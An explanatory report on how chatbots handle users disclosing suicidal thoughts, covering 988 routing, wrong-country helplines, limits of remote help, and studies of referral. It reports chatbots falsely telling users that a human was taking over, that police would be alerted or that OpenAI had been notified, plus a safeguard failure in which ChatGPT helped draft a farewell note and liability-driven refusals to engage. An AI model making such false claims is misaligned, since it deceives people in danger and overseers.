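For most of its history, 988 sent each call to a crisis centre by the area code of the caller's phone number, although many people assume that a crisis line can detect callers' locations. Someone who had moved from Ohio to Oregon and kept their old number would reach a counsellor in Ohio, who was unlikely to know which clinics in Oregon were open.

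The largest US mobile carriers began to change this in autumn 2024 with a method called georouting. The carrier converts the phone's location into a broad geographic area and shares that area, but not the precise location, with the 988 system, which sends the call to the centre serving it (Washington State Department of Health, *Georouting of Calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, 2024). In October 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (2024), the US telecoms regulator, made georouting compulsory for mobile voice calls to 988.

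Georouting is coming more slowly to text messages. In *Implementation of the National Suicide Hotline Act of 2018* (2025), the regulator gave nationwide carriers until April 2027 to supply georouting data for texts, and other providers until October 2028. Until a carrier supplies this data, its customers' texts are routed by area code. The solution under development uses county-level location data. Some respondents objected that this is too coarse for sending emergency services, but the regulator excluded exact locations to protect users' privacy.

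The regulator distinguishes georouting from geolocation, which transmits a precise position such as a street address. Knowing a caller's county helps a counsellor recommend a clinic, but a county can contain a million people, so it is not enough to find the caller. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that states are answering a larger share of calls themselves, with counsellors who are more likely to know local services.

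If a caller in immediate danger cannot or will not give an address, the 988 counsellor gives 911 whatever information is available. According to the 988 Lifeline, this is the phone number of a caller or texter, or the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) of someone using web chat, and these often do not show the person's actual location. Communications Daily (2023) quoted an estimate that tracing someone who has given no location takes 15 to 90 minutes. Only about 3% of 988 calls require an emergency response, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Privacy-Location Paradox*. But in those calls, 988 depends heavily on the person saying where they are, much as a chatbot does.

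### Helplines for the wrong country

Recommending a helpline requires much less than an address, since the country is usually enough. Several chatbots have failed even at this.

For *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, published in The Verge in December 2025, Robert Hart told a range of chatbots from London that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini gave correct British numbers at once. Character.AI, Claude and DeepSeek pointed him to American lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI first refused to answer, then gave him resources for Florida. Replika ignored the disclosure and gave British numbers only when he repeated the request. Among apps built for mental health support, Earkick and Therachat gave lists of American numbers and Ash gave 988.

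A larger study found the same fault. Researchers at Wroclaw Medical University in Poland sent 29 chatbots a series of increasingly worrying messages modelled on the Columbia scale. Scienceline reports that 18 of the 23 chatbots that advised the user to seek emergency care first gave numbers for another country. The university calls getting the correct emergency number the biggest problem in its own account, *AI in Mental Health Crisis*.

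Missing information explains only some of these failures. When Hart asked the chatbots where he was, those from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered correctly. Meta AI and Claude therefore had access to his location but still gave him American numbers. Grok and DeepSeek said they did not have his location, but they could have asked for it before answering. Experts told Hart that asking first would have been better than giving a wrong number and then asking. A person in acute distress may not have the energy to work out what went wrong, and may take the useless answer as another sign that there is no help.

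A location estimated from the network can also be wrong. When Hart used a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere, ChatGPT and Gemini gave numbers for the country he had selected. That was reasonable in a test, but someone in Leeds who had left a VPN set to Canada would get Canadian numbers. The safest design is probably for the chatbot to use the estimate, name the assumed country and invite the user to correct it.

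Some of the faults have been fixed. Meta attributed its chatbot's behaviour to a technical error, and when Hart repeated his request, it guided him to local resources. When he retried Ash, it still recommended 988 in the conversation, but a box with the correct British resources also appeared. Character.AI promised further international changes in the following months. It is unclear how far the other companies have fixed the problem, and Hart's retests in London do not show what a user in Nairobi or Lima would receive. A sample reply that Saltz and Leibowicz reprinted in 2026 does not require the chatbot to know where the user is. It lists numbers for the United States, Canada and Britain and links to an international directory. This is better than a single wrong number, but users elsewhere must still search for their own.

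### What voice, video, location and wearables would add

Several chatbots now accept speech as well as text, and some accept live video. Phones can report their location to within metres, and watches record heart rate and movement. In principle, these sources could fill in much of the table above.

Speech could reveal slurring, crying or another person in the background if the system analyses the sound itself. Some voice products first convert speech to text, which removes most of these clues. Wärdig and Hultsjö cite earlier research in which patients admitted to psychiatric clinics after a suicide attempt spoke more slowly and quietly and had less expressive faces. This is a difference between groups, so a company that wanted to use it as an alarm would need to know how many people who are merely tired, depressed or speaking late at night sound the same. The Swedish staff also found both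 calm and agitated voices hard to interpret when they did not know the patient.

Video gives the most direct view of the surroundings. The American Psychiatric Association advises clinicians to watch for agitation, signs of intoxication and hazards within the patient's reach. The Maryland Department of Health adds changes in the patient's appearance, the state of the room and new people in the home. A chatbot with access to a camera could in principle look for the same things. It could also ask Dana to show that she had moved something out of reach, which is the closest a remote helper can come to confirming that she has taken an agreed step. But the person holding the phone decides where to point it and when to turn it off. Even if the camera shows an empty table, the chatbot cannot see what is in the next room or what happens after the call.

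Precise device location would help establish where a user is, which 988 often cannot do. However, it gives the position of the phone, usually without the floor or flat number, and the phone may not be with its owner. The user normally has to grant permission, and someone who fears a police visit may refuse. Location also doesn't show whether the user has a means of suicide at hand, is injured or is with someone else.

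Wearable devices provide the least information about a user's surroundings. The American Psychiatric Association suggests that clinicians consider heart rate monitors and activity trackers when deciding whether a patient needs emergency services, but it gives no error rates for this use. A racing heart may be due to panic, exercise or a fever, and several hours without movement may mean sleep, an injury or a watch left on a table. These readings could help a clinician who is already talking to the patient and can ask about them, but they are much less useful as a stand-alone alarm.

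Continuous monitoring also makes false alarms more common, because every reading is another chance for one. Suppose that a watch checks its wearer once an hour and wrongly signals danger in only one check in a thousand. A week has 168 hours, so among 1,000 wearers who are all perfectly safe, it makes 168,000 checks and produces about 168 false alarms. If the errors are independent of one another, the share of safe wearers with at least one false alarm in the week is

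1 − 0.999¹⁶⁸ ≈ 0.155

or about 15%. In reality the errors would probably cluster, so that fewer people had more alarms each, but the total would be the same. The error rate here is invented. Any company that proposes such a system would need to publish the real one per week of wear, since a figure per reading can look excellent and still mean constant alarms.

Combining signals should help, because a worrying message, slurred speech and a phone location on a bridge are stronger evidence together than any one alone. But the system would still be estimating danger from a distance, and a user who wanted to hide could leave the phone at home.

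### What "cannot assess" means

A chatbot can do part of a risk assessment by asking about history, intent, plan, means and circumstances, noticing contradictions and weighing the answers. Many chatbots do not do this, although they could. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists reviewed how seven chatbots handled a crisis scenario and criticised the chatbots for not doing an appropriate risk assessment and not being directive enough. Chatbots could address much of that criticism by asking better questions, which does not require seeing the user's surroundings.

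A text chatbot cannot establish on its own the physical facts that a user's immediate safety depends on, or confirm that the user has changed them.

Text doesn't convey a user's voice, face or background noise, so a human counsellor working by text has some of the same limits as a chatbot. Speech and video reduce these limits.

Other limits come from product design. A company decides whether its chatbot asks where the user is, uses a location it already has, keeps an emergency contact or remembers that the user described an earlier attempt. Giving a helpline for the wrong country is a design problem, because a single question about the user's location would prevent most of these errors.

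The remaining limits apply to any remote helper, however skilled. Nobody at a distance can search a room, see beyond the camera's view or be sure that an item moved out of reach will stay there. Clinicians therefore arrange for someone to be physically present, though even that leaves the person's intent uncertain. In the Sona study, one participant texted a clinician about current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police met the participant in person, who denied any intention to die.

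## Why a chatbot cannot step in, and false claims that help is coming

When the clinician in the Sona study could not reach an emergency contact, they could still call someone else. A chatbot usually cannot do anything comparable, even if it has correctly understood everything Dana wrote, because it has no physical presence, no connection to people who could help, and no authority to call on them.

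| What is missing | In Dana's case | Could engineering supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Nobody can sit with her, move something out of her reach or take her to hospital | No. A chatbot can at best bring a person who does these things |
| Connection | The chatbot has no line to a dispatcher, a clinician or her sister | Largely, yes |
| Authority | The chatbot has no licence, no accountable person on duty and no agreed standing with emergency services | No. This takes staff, agreements and law |

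A crisis counsellor on the phone lacks presence too, but can get someone else to go.

### Connection and authority

A language model only produces text, but developers can connect it to other software, usually called tools, that lets it act. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding program carries it out, for instance by sending a message or dialling a number. AI agents already send emails and make phone calls this way, so it is technically possible for a chatbot to ring a crisis service. However, consumer chatbots generally have no link to dispatchers or clinicians. In August 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, ChatGPT could not alert a user's family or a professional, and OpenAI was exploring one-click messages and calls to emergency services. ChatGPT has since gained a Trusted Contact feature that can alert one person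 if the user has set it up.

Even with a working phone line, a chatbot would have to reach the right dispatcher, give a usable address and answer questions. If every flag led to a call, the imaginary detector that wrongly flagged 9,985 people in a million would also cause about ten million unnecessary emergency calls a week at a service with a billion weekly users. Someone has to decide which flags justify a call, and that depends partly on who has the authority to decide.

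Clinicians get some of their authority from a licence, which brings duties and powers. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician who has studied chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that he has a responsibility to intervene when he thinks a patient is at high risk. With such patients, doctors can even "put a hold on their civil liberties", a power he said society has decided to accept. Chatbots have no such responsibility, and in his view they have mostly responded by recommending a hotline, which leaves the person to seek help.

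A crisis service also has a person on duty who makes the decision and is accountable if it is wrong. Software cannot fill that role. The AI adviser Cassie Kozyrkov made this point about a much less serious case, in which Sam, a support agent at the coding company Cursor, turned out to be a bot that invented answers. AI "can't take responsibility for those mistakes", she wrote in a post that Fortune quoted, so the responsibility falls on the company.

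When an organisation has an agreement with emergency services, the dispatcher knows what kind of organisation is calling, what it has checked and whom to ring back. An automated caller without such an agreement would probably have to persuade each dispatcher that the emergency was real.

The missing licence matters less than it may seem. Dana's neighbour has no licence and can still ring an ambulance for her. A licence matters for the power to detain someone and for some duties to act, but not for sending a message to a sister. Companies could also supply much of the missing authority by employing clinicians and making agreements with crisis services. Of the three, only physical presence is permanently impossible for a chatbot. Even one with good connections and a clinician behind it would depend on other people to be there in person.

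### What the people around Sophie Rottenberg did not know

Better replies do not remove these limits, as the case of Sophie Rottenberg shows. She had left her job as a health policy analyst in Washington and, in the autumn of 2024, moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a Cornell University psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. He helped her find a local therapist, and her parents arranged for her to see doctors about her physical health. They knew she was anxious and sleeping badly and, by Thanksgiving, that she was depressed. In December, two months before her death, she told them she was suicidal but played it down, according to a New York Times essay by her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley. Neither her parents nor her closest friend knew how deep her distress was, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal.

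She told much more to "Harry", the therapist persona she had set up in ChatGPT. NPR reports that the log runs to nearly 1,800 pages. Her friend found it on her laptop months after her death.

Much of Harry's advice was sensible. According to NPR's broadcast about the case, it was reasonable and evidence-based when Rottenberg described her anxiety. Reiley also acknowledged this in her essay, *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), which the blog Up@dawn 2.0 excerpted. Harry recommended professional help and a list of emergency contacts, and advised a form of means safety. But Rottenberg, who was unwell and ashamed of it, had to take all of these steps herself. Reiley told NPR that her daughter was unable to act on much of the advice, and suspects that the long bulleted lists made it easy to ignore.

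The replies also had serious faults, so the case does not show what happens when a chatbot responds perfectly. Harry gave advice about medication as if it were a qualified professional, did not assess her risk and did not challenge her harsh judgements of herself. At one point a safeguard failed and Harry helped her with a farewell note. Even the good advice reached only her, while a psychologist who studied depression and wanted to help was living in the same house.

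A clinician who heard the same things would have been expected to assess the danger and write a safety plan with her, and could have involved her parents if she agreed. If the danger had become serious and she had refused, the clinician might have acted without her agreement. In KTVU's *OpenAI encouraged California teen to carry out suicide, lawsuit claims*, a therapist explained that clinicians learn to break confidentiality when a patient has a plan, a method or the means. Many clinicians would weigh the circumstances more than that rule suggests. Breaking confidentiality also doesn't have to involve the police, and in this case it could have meant calling her father.

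A chatbot can still do some of what a clinician does, because some of that work is persuasion. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought Harry had missed the chance to tell Rottenberg that many people have felt as she did and have found someone to trust. Harry could also have helped her work out how to tell her therapist, or how to be franker with her parents. Current chatbots rarely make such attempts. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused outside help (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). The chatbots still urged the user to get help in 8,818 later replies, but they asked what was stopping the user in only 173 (2%) of those.

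ChatGPT gave Rottenberg the number for 988, but it is unclear whether she used it. It is also unclear whether she would have told a clinician what she told Harry, since she did not tell her therapist. Reiley believes that the chatbot catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst, but without it, Rottenberg might have told nobody how bad things were. Even a clinician who knew everything might not have been able to prevent her death.

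Reiley told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that a chatbot should alert the authorities when a user announces a definite plan. According to the psychologist Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association, part of a chatbot's appeal is that it is always available and does not judge. Some people may also confide in it because it cannot ring anyone, and alerts could deter them. If Rottenberg had known that Harry could contact her parents, she might have accepted that or stopped writing to Harry about suicide, and it is impossible to tell from her case which she would have done.

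### The messages in the Shamblin case

Rottenberg at least had no reason to think Harry had called anyone. In other cases, ChatGPT allegedly told users in danger that a human was about to step in when nobody was.

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to withdraw from his family and, on his last night, to end his life. No court has ruled on these claims. The case is part of a coordinated proceeding in California with similar lawsuits, according to Tech Justice Law's page on *Shamblin v. OpenAI*. CNN reporters Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera (2025) reviewed nearly 70 pages of the final conversation and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages, and also found that the chatbot had repeatedly encouraged him.

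Shamblin's parents had stepped in once, five weeks before he died. His father could see from its location that Shamblin's phone had not left the flat for days. When its battery died, he called the police, who broke down the door and found his son safe. At the time, the family did not know that Shamblin had written to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts two weeks earlier.

In early July, after another such disclosure, ChatGPT sent Shamblin a message that it was "letting a human take over", that this person was trained for such moments, and that he should wait. When Shamblin asked whether it could really do that, the reply was that it could not, and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became heavy. The Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint*, on behalf of his parents, alleges that ChatGPT contacted nobody and that the handover function did not exist.

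ChatGPT made the same promise again on his last night. CNN reports that it first did so after more than four hours of conversation, when he had made clear that he was about to act, and that it gave a crisis line number only when he repeated himself. The complaint lists five such messages in the final minutes, one of them with the number for 988. ChatGPT's last reply before his death did not offer help. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT notified no one.

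A false handoff is a message telling a user that a human has taken over, or is about to, when this is not true. It can do more harm than admitting that nobody can come. If Dana reads that a counsellor is joining the chat, she may wait instead of calling 988 or her sister. When no one arrives, she may conclude that people do not want to help her, and she has less reason to trust a real offer later. Shamblin had already learned in July that the message was false, so he probably had little reason to believe it on his last night.

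Another lawsuit, *Enneking v. OpenAI*, concerns Joshua Enneking, who died by suicide in August 2025. According to Tech Justice Law's page on the case, ChatGPT had told him that it would escalate imminent plans for suicide so that police could intervene. His mother's lawyers allege that he spent hours on the day he died telling it about such plans, hoping that someone would come, and that no one did. If this is true, the false claim led him to seek help in a conversation that no person was monitoring.

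Anyone who sees a message like this should contact a crisis line, emergency services or someone nearby directly, rather than wait for the promised help.

### How a chatbot can announce help that does not exist

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the conversation so far, and picks one. The probability of a whole sentence of n tokens is the product of these steps:

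P(sentence | conversation) = P(t₁ | conversation) × P(t₂ | conversation, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | conversation, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This formula does not depend on whether a counsellor is on duty, unless the developer has put that information into the conversation. The sentence "a human is taking over" can be very probable just because it fits. The text that models learn from probably includes customer service chats and helpline scripts where a sentence like this comes just before a real transfer. Later training may make such sentences even more likely, because developers reward replies that human raters or other models judge to be caring and safe, and a promise of human help looks like both to a rater who sees only the text.

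To transfer the user, the model would also have to send a request to a tool that connects them to someone. Without such a tool, the sentence appears on the screen and nothing else happens.

It is unclear whether a model wrote the messages Shamblin received or safety software inserted them as fixed text when it detected danger. The complaint calls them pop-ups, and the same phrase returned about three weeks after it first appeared, which would fit fixed text. But the July message addressed him by name and was partly in lower case, like the rest of the chat, which looks more like the model's own writing. A third possibility is that OpenAI trained the model on sample replies that contained the phrase. ChatGPT's explanation that the message was automatic does not prove that it was, because the model generated that explanation in the same way as everything else it wrote.

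The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian, shows how unreliable such explanations are. Brooks was not suicidal, but weeks of conversations with ChatGPT had convinced him that he had made a great mathematical discovery. When he realised that he had not, he asked the chatbot to tell OpenAI what had happened, and it repeatedly assured him that it had. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later studied the complete log, and these false assurances were among his findings (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot file such reports, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. An OpenAI help page explains that users have to make the report themselves, through a web form or the thumbs-down button under a message.

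Brooks was sceptical and asked for proof. Futurism reports that ChatGPT responded by making up another claim, that the conversation had automatically triggered a critical alert inside the company. Shamblin asked much the same question and got a denial. A user therefore cannot check a chatbot's claim by asking the chatbot, because true and false answers can sound equally confident.

### Whether current chatbots still do it

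OpenAI has not specifically addressed the false handoff in its public response. In its statement to CNN, the company called Shamblin's death heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. It also said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October 2025 to recognise distress better, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support. The complaint concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from its consumer app.

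The available studies address the question only indirectly. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One category covered messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, including by making commitments it could not keep. All 19 people had received messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed sentience. But most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, and the researchers had sought out people who had been harmed. The category was also hard to apply. In a check on 20 messages, the language model that sorted them put 14 in this category, and most of the human raters agreed on only 5 of those 14. The study is good evidence that chatbots make such claims, but it doesn't show how often they do.

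Nepal and colleagues tested much newer models, though they measured whether chatbots admitted their limits and not whether they made false promises. Across 17 chatbots, an average of 35.5% of replies after the user refused outside help mentioned some limitation, such as being an AI or being unable to be there in person. The range was very wide:

| Chatbot | Replies that acknowledged a limitation |
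|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol, its successor | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, its successor | 1.3% |

In four of the five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one acknowledged its limits less often. Omitting a limitation is different from making a false claim, and a chatbot that says in every message that it is only an AI could become tiresome or seem cold. But if a chatbot never says that nobody can come, a user may assume otherwise. One reply from Claude Opus 5 included "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This is true in the sense that the app will answer the next message, but a frightened person could take it to mean more. The researchers used developer interfaces without the additional instructions that consumer apps may contain, so the apps may behave differently.

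A direct test would be fairly easy to run. A simulated user could disclose suicidal thoughts, then ask whether anyone has been told, whether a person is reading and whether help is on its way. Testers could check the answers against the facts, whereas clinicians often disagree about what makes a good reply. Any claim to have contacted someone is false if the chatbot cannot do so, and if it can, testers can compare its claims with the software's logs.

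If a false claim that help is coming is a fixed message, the company can simply delete it. Training can make such claims rarer in text that a model composes, but cannot guarantee that they never appear. A safer design would leave the notice to the software that connects the user to a human, which would display it only after the human has accepted the conversation. A separate check could block any reply containing a claim of a handoff that the software has not recorded.

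Accuracy about whether help is coming matters even more when a chatbot has real escalation features. OpenAI may notify a person chosen by a ChatGPT user, but only if the user has set up Trusted Contact. If Dana asks whether anyone knows about her, the model can answer correctly only if it has access to whether she has a contact, whether a reviewer has looked at her case and whether a message has been sent to the contact.

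## Referral to a helpline and what users do with it

When a user discloses suicidal thoughts, nearly every chatbot recommends outside help, usually a crisis line. Referral is the easiest step in a crisis response because it requires no staff on duty, no address for the user and no agreement with emergency services. California has required it of companion chatbots since January 2026. But its value depends on how many users then call, and on what the chatbot does when they say they won't.

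### After the user says no

Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots from eight companies, including the model that serves free users of ChatGPT. Each conversation opened with one of 15 statements they had adapted from the Columbia scale. Five statements expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed active thoughts of suicide, and five expressed an intention to act. Whenever a reply recommended outside help, the scripted user declined it, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history so the researchers could see whether the chatbot would return to the danger unprompted.

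In 2,542 of the 2,550 conversations (99.7%), the first reply contained a referral, almost always to a specific service. Nearly three quarters of first replies also included a question about the user's safety.

The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after a user first refused it. The researchers counted how many refusals it took before each chatbot stopped, and called this its persistence. The average ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94, out of a possible 10, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Chatbots persisted only slightly longer, by an average of 1.26 refusals, with users who had stated an intention to act than with those who had a passive wish to be dead.

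The other results don't support treating persistence as a safety score. In this table, the first and last columns give shares of conversations, and the middle two give shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Advised means safety | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 99.3% |
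| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, its successor | 20.7% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 66.1% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 28.9% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always repeated the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral immediately but asked about safety in every reply, and in three quarters of its conversations it recommended help again after the user had moved on to medieval history. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to doing all of these things, and its successor did most of them less. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one persisted less. Average persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines and only slightly in the others.

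The chatbots did not ask what was stopping the user. A counsellor would probably start with that question, because someone who fears the police needs a different answer from someone who has no phone.

The scripted user had no age, history or reason for refusing, and used the same refusals in every conversation. A real person might soften, explain or get angry. As with the study's other results, the models may behave differently in consumer apps. A language model coded the content of the replies, and one person checked 100 of them. Nobody knows how often a chatbot should repeat a referral. The study counted referrals but could not show whether a fifth or tenth would persuade anyone.

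### Why another study found so many failures

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, reports a result that seems to contradict the 99.7%. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model had fully recognised a crisis, it then missed at least one "resource action" that a clinician had specified.

DistressBench is a test from Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. For each conversation, they also listed the things a good reply should do, about ten on average, by largely rewriting a language model's draft. Three language models then graded the replies of 25 models against these lists. Some items were about recognising the crisis and others about resources, such as the particular crisis service or safety step the situation called for. A reply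 that gave the 988 number could therefore still fail if the clinician had asked for something more specific.

To find out what was missing, Rein and colleagues examined a random 200 of the failed conversations, with a language model doing the first pass. In 94.5% of them the model had offered some route to human help, and in 77% it had named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% contained no route at all. If the sample is typical, the share of recognised crises in which the user got no referral of any kind is

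0.353 × 0.055 ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. That is much closer to the result of Nepal and colleagues, who counted any suggestion to contact another person. The remaining difference may come from the material and the timing. The users in Nepal's study stated their suicidal thoughts outright, while some of those in DistressBench only hinted at them. DistressBench also graded only the last reply. In 21% of the longer conversations in the sample, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out at the end.

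Chatbots nearly always refer users to a helpline, but the referral is often generic. The median model satisfied 94.5% of the items on avoiding harm (weighted by importance), 70.3% of those on resources and only 46.0% of those on calming the situation. Scores were about the same whether the user was thinking about self-harm, planning it or already acting on it.

The researchers also showed 22 of the models one of their own deficient replies next to one that included the missing item, and asked which was better. The models mostly chose their own. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of their explanations included an argument for leaving it out. The omissions are therefore not only due to a lack of ability. The models may have learned a poor standard, or the clinicians' lists may require too much, and the study cannot show which.

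The scoring lists may be a poor measure of how good a reply is. Longer replies scored higher, and the top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 for the typical model. A person in crisis may not read that much, just as Sophie Rottenberg may have ignored ChatGPT's long lists. Whether clinicians said they would send a reply was also only weakly related to how many items it met. Meta, which bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, had the top three models, but this has little bearing on the 35.3% figure, which pools all 25 models.

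### How many people make the call

No study seems to have followed users of a general-purpose chatbot from a helpline referral to a call. The closest evidence comes from search engines, a peer support app and a helpline's website.

*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign that ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019. When people searched for certain terms related to suicide, Google showed them an advertisement that led to a page with a link to the national hotline. Google displayed the advertisement 16,505 times, and people clicked on it 664 times. The hotline received 101 calls as a result, equal to 15% of the clicks and 0.6% of the displays. Some searchers were probably students or worried relatives, and one person may have seen the advertisement several times, so the share of people in danger who called could be much higher.

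Search engines also put helpline notices above their results. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, compared Google, which showed such notices in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan, with Bing, which then showed them only in the United States and Britain. They found no sign that the notices made people search about suicide again more or less often. But they could observe only searches and clicks, not whether someone read the number and dialled it. Onie and colleagues mention American reports that the notices had in some instances raised calls to the hotline by 10%.

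People hesitate to make contact even on a helpline's own website. The Dutch helpline 113 offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts, which about 3,800 people complete each month. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70% score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

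Referral is still worthwhile when few people act on it, because it is easy to provide and reaches so many people. Roughly 1.5 million people a week may be telling ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent. If 0.6% of them called a crisis line, that would be about 9,000 callers a week. The 0.6% comes from a different setting, so this estimate only illustrates the scale.

Many people who get through to a helpline say it helped. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Gould, 2025) cites interviews with 155 users of the Veterans Crisis Line. Nearly 83% of the suicidal callers among them said the contact had helped stop them from killing themselves. But the line had referred all 155 to a hospital's suicide prevention team, so the interviews probably missed callers who gave up early or refused further help.

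### Trials of better referrals

A better referral might persuade more people to act on it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested this on Koko, an anonymous app whose users post about their troubles and support each other. Over six weeks in 2017, classifiers and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services.

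Koko had already assigned each user at random to one of two versions. Nothing more happened for 805 of the 1,580 users. The app asked the other 775 to be honest about how likely they were to try the services, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of common reasons for not calling, and choosing one brought up a short message about it.

The most common reason was "I just want to chat" (53.1%). Others included not wanting anyone to call the police (42.5%) and feeling that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%). Some people did not trust professionals or had no phone. The app told people who feared the police that police rescues happened in fewer than 1% of cases. A chatbot that copied this message would need a current figure, since about 3% of 988 calls now require an emergency response.

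Later (after about 11 hours, typically), the app asked whether they had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra messages said yes, against 39.8% of the others. But 59% of the participants never answered. Counting all of them as people who did not use a service gives 20.5% and 16.1%. On those figures, the number of people who must get the longer version for one more to use a crisis service is

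1 ÷ (0.2051 − 0.1614) ≈ 23

This would be a very good result for a few automated sentences. However, the trial relied on users' own reports, and there is some reason to doubt them. Of those who had told the app they were not in crisis, 40.7% later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these people had concealed a real crisis, but some may have given a false or careless answer. Morris is also a co-founder of Koko.

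The Dutch helpline then tried a similar approach and recorded behaviour directly. Van der Burgt and colleagues recruited 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and did not say they were very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose a reason for their reluctance. Half received a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half received general advice. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those with the tailored message clicked the helpline link, against 35.7% of those with the general advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tailored group rated themselves as more likely to make contact later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale), but because the helpline is anonymous, the researchers could not find out whether they did.

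These results may be less contradictory than they look. In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was holding them back, so the comparison tested only the message that followed. In the Koko trial, only one group was asked. Perhaps the question helps more than the message sent in reply. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that their opening question may have had its own effect, and they found no link between the reasons people explored and whether they later used a service. Neither trial was designed to test this idea, but if it is right, chatbots that urge users to get help without asking what is stopping them leave out the most useful part.

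The trials also covered different obstacles to using a helpline. In the Netherlands, the most common was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough". Koko's users had often given a similar reason in earlier research, but the designers left it off the menu because they could not determine automatically whether the person was wrong. A chatbot could at least ask a few more questions before answering.

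Evidence on other improvements is thin. In a randomised trial that Onie and colleagues ran in Australia in 2022, web pages tailored to the visitor's age did no better than a general one, but the trial did not measure the effect of the advertisements on calls. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that applies the Koko approach to services such as 988 at the moment a person reports suicidal thoughts. The study covered only development and usability, so it does not yet give reason to expect more calls.

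### Whether the chatbot should keep talking

A company can have its chatbot show a helpline number and decline to say more about suicide, or let it continue the conversation. People who favour stopping fear that further talk will replace human help. A chatbot is easier to talk to than a stranger on a crisis line, and a user who feels a little better after an hour with one may see no reason to call anyone. Across 17 chatbots, Nepal and colleagues found that the sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support (rank correlation −0.80, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). This lends the worry some support, although they do not argue for ending conversations. Gatekeeper training, by contrast, teaches helpers to connect the person to help and not become their main support. Safeguards also become less reliable as conversations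 get longer, which is another reason to keep them short.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that some companies have their chatbots refuse to engage beyond a standard referral mainly to limit their own liability, and that this abandons people who have nobody else to turn to. A teenager who is talking about their distress for the first time may feel dismissed by a templated message and be less willing to try again. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to act more like gatekeepers, staying with the person during the referral and looking for a next step the person can manage, such as practising a call to a crisis line with the chatbot.

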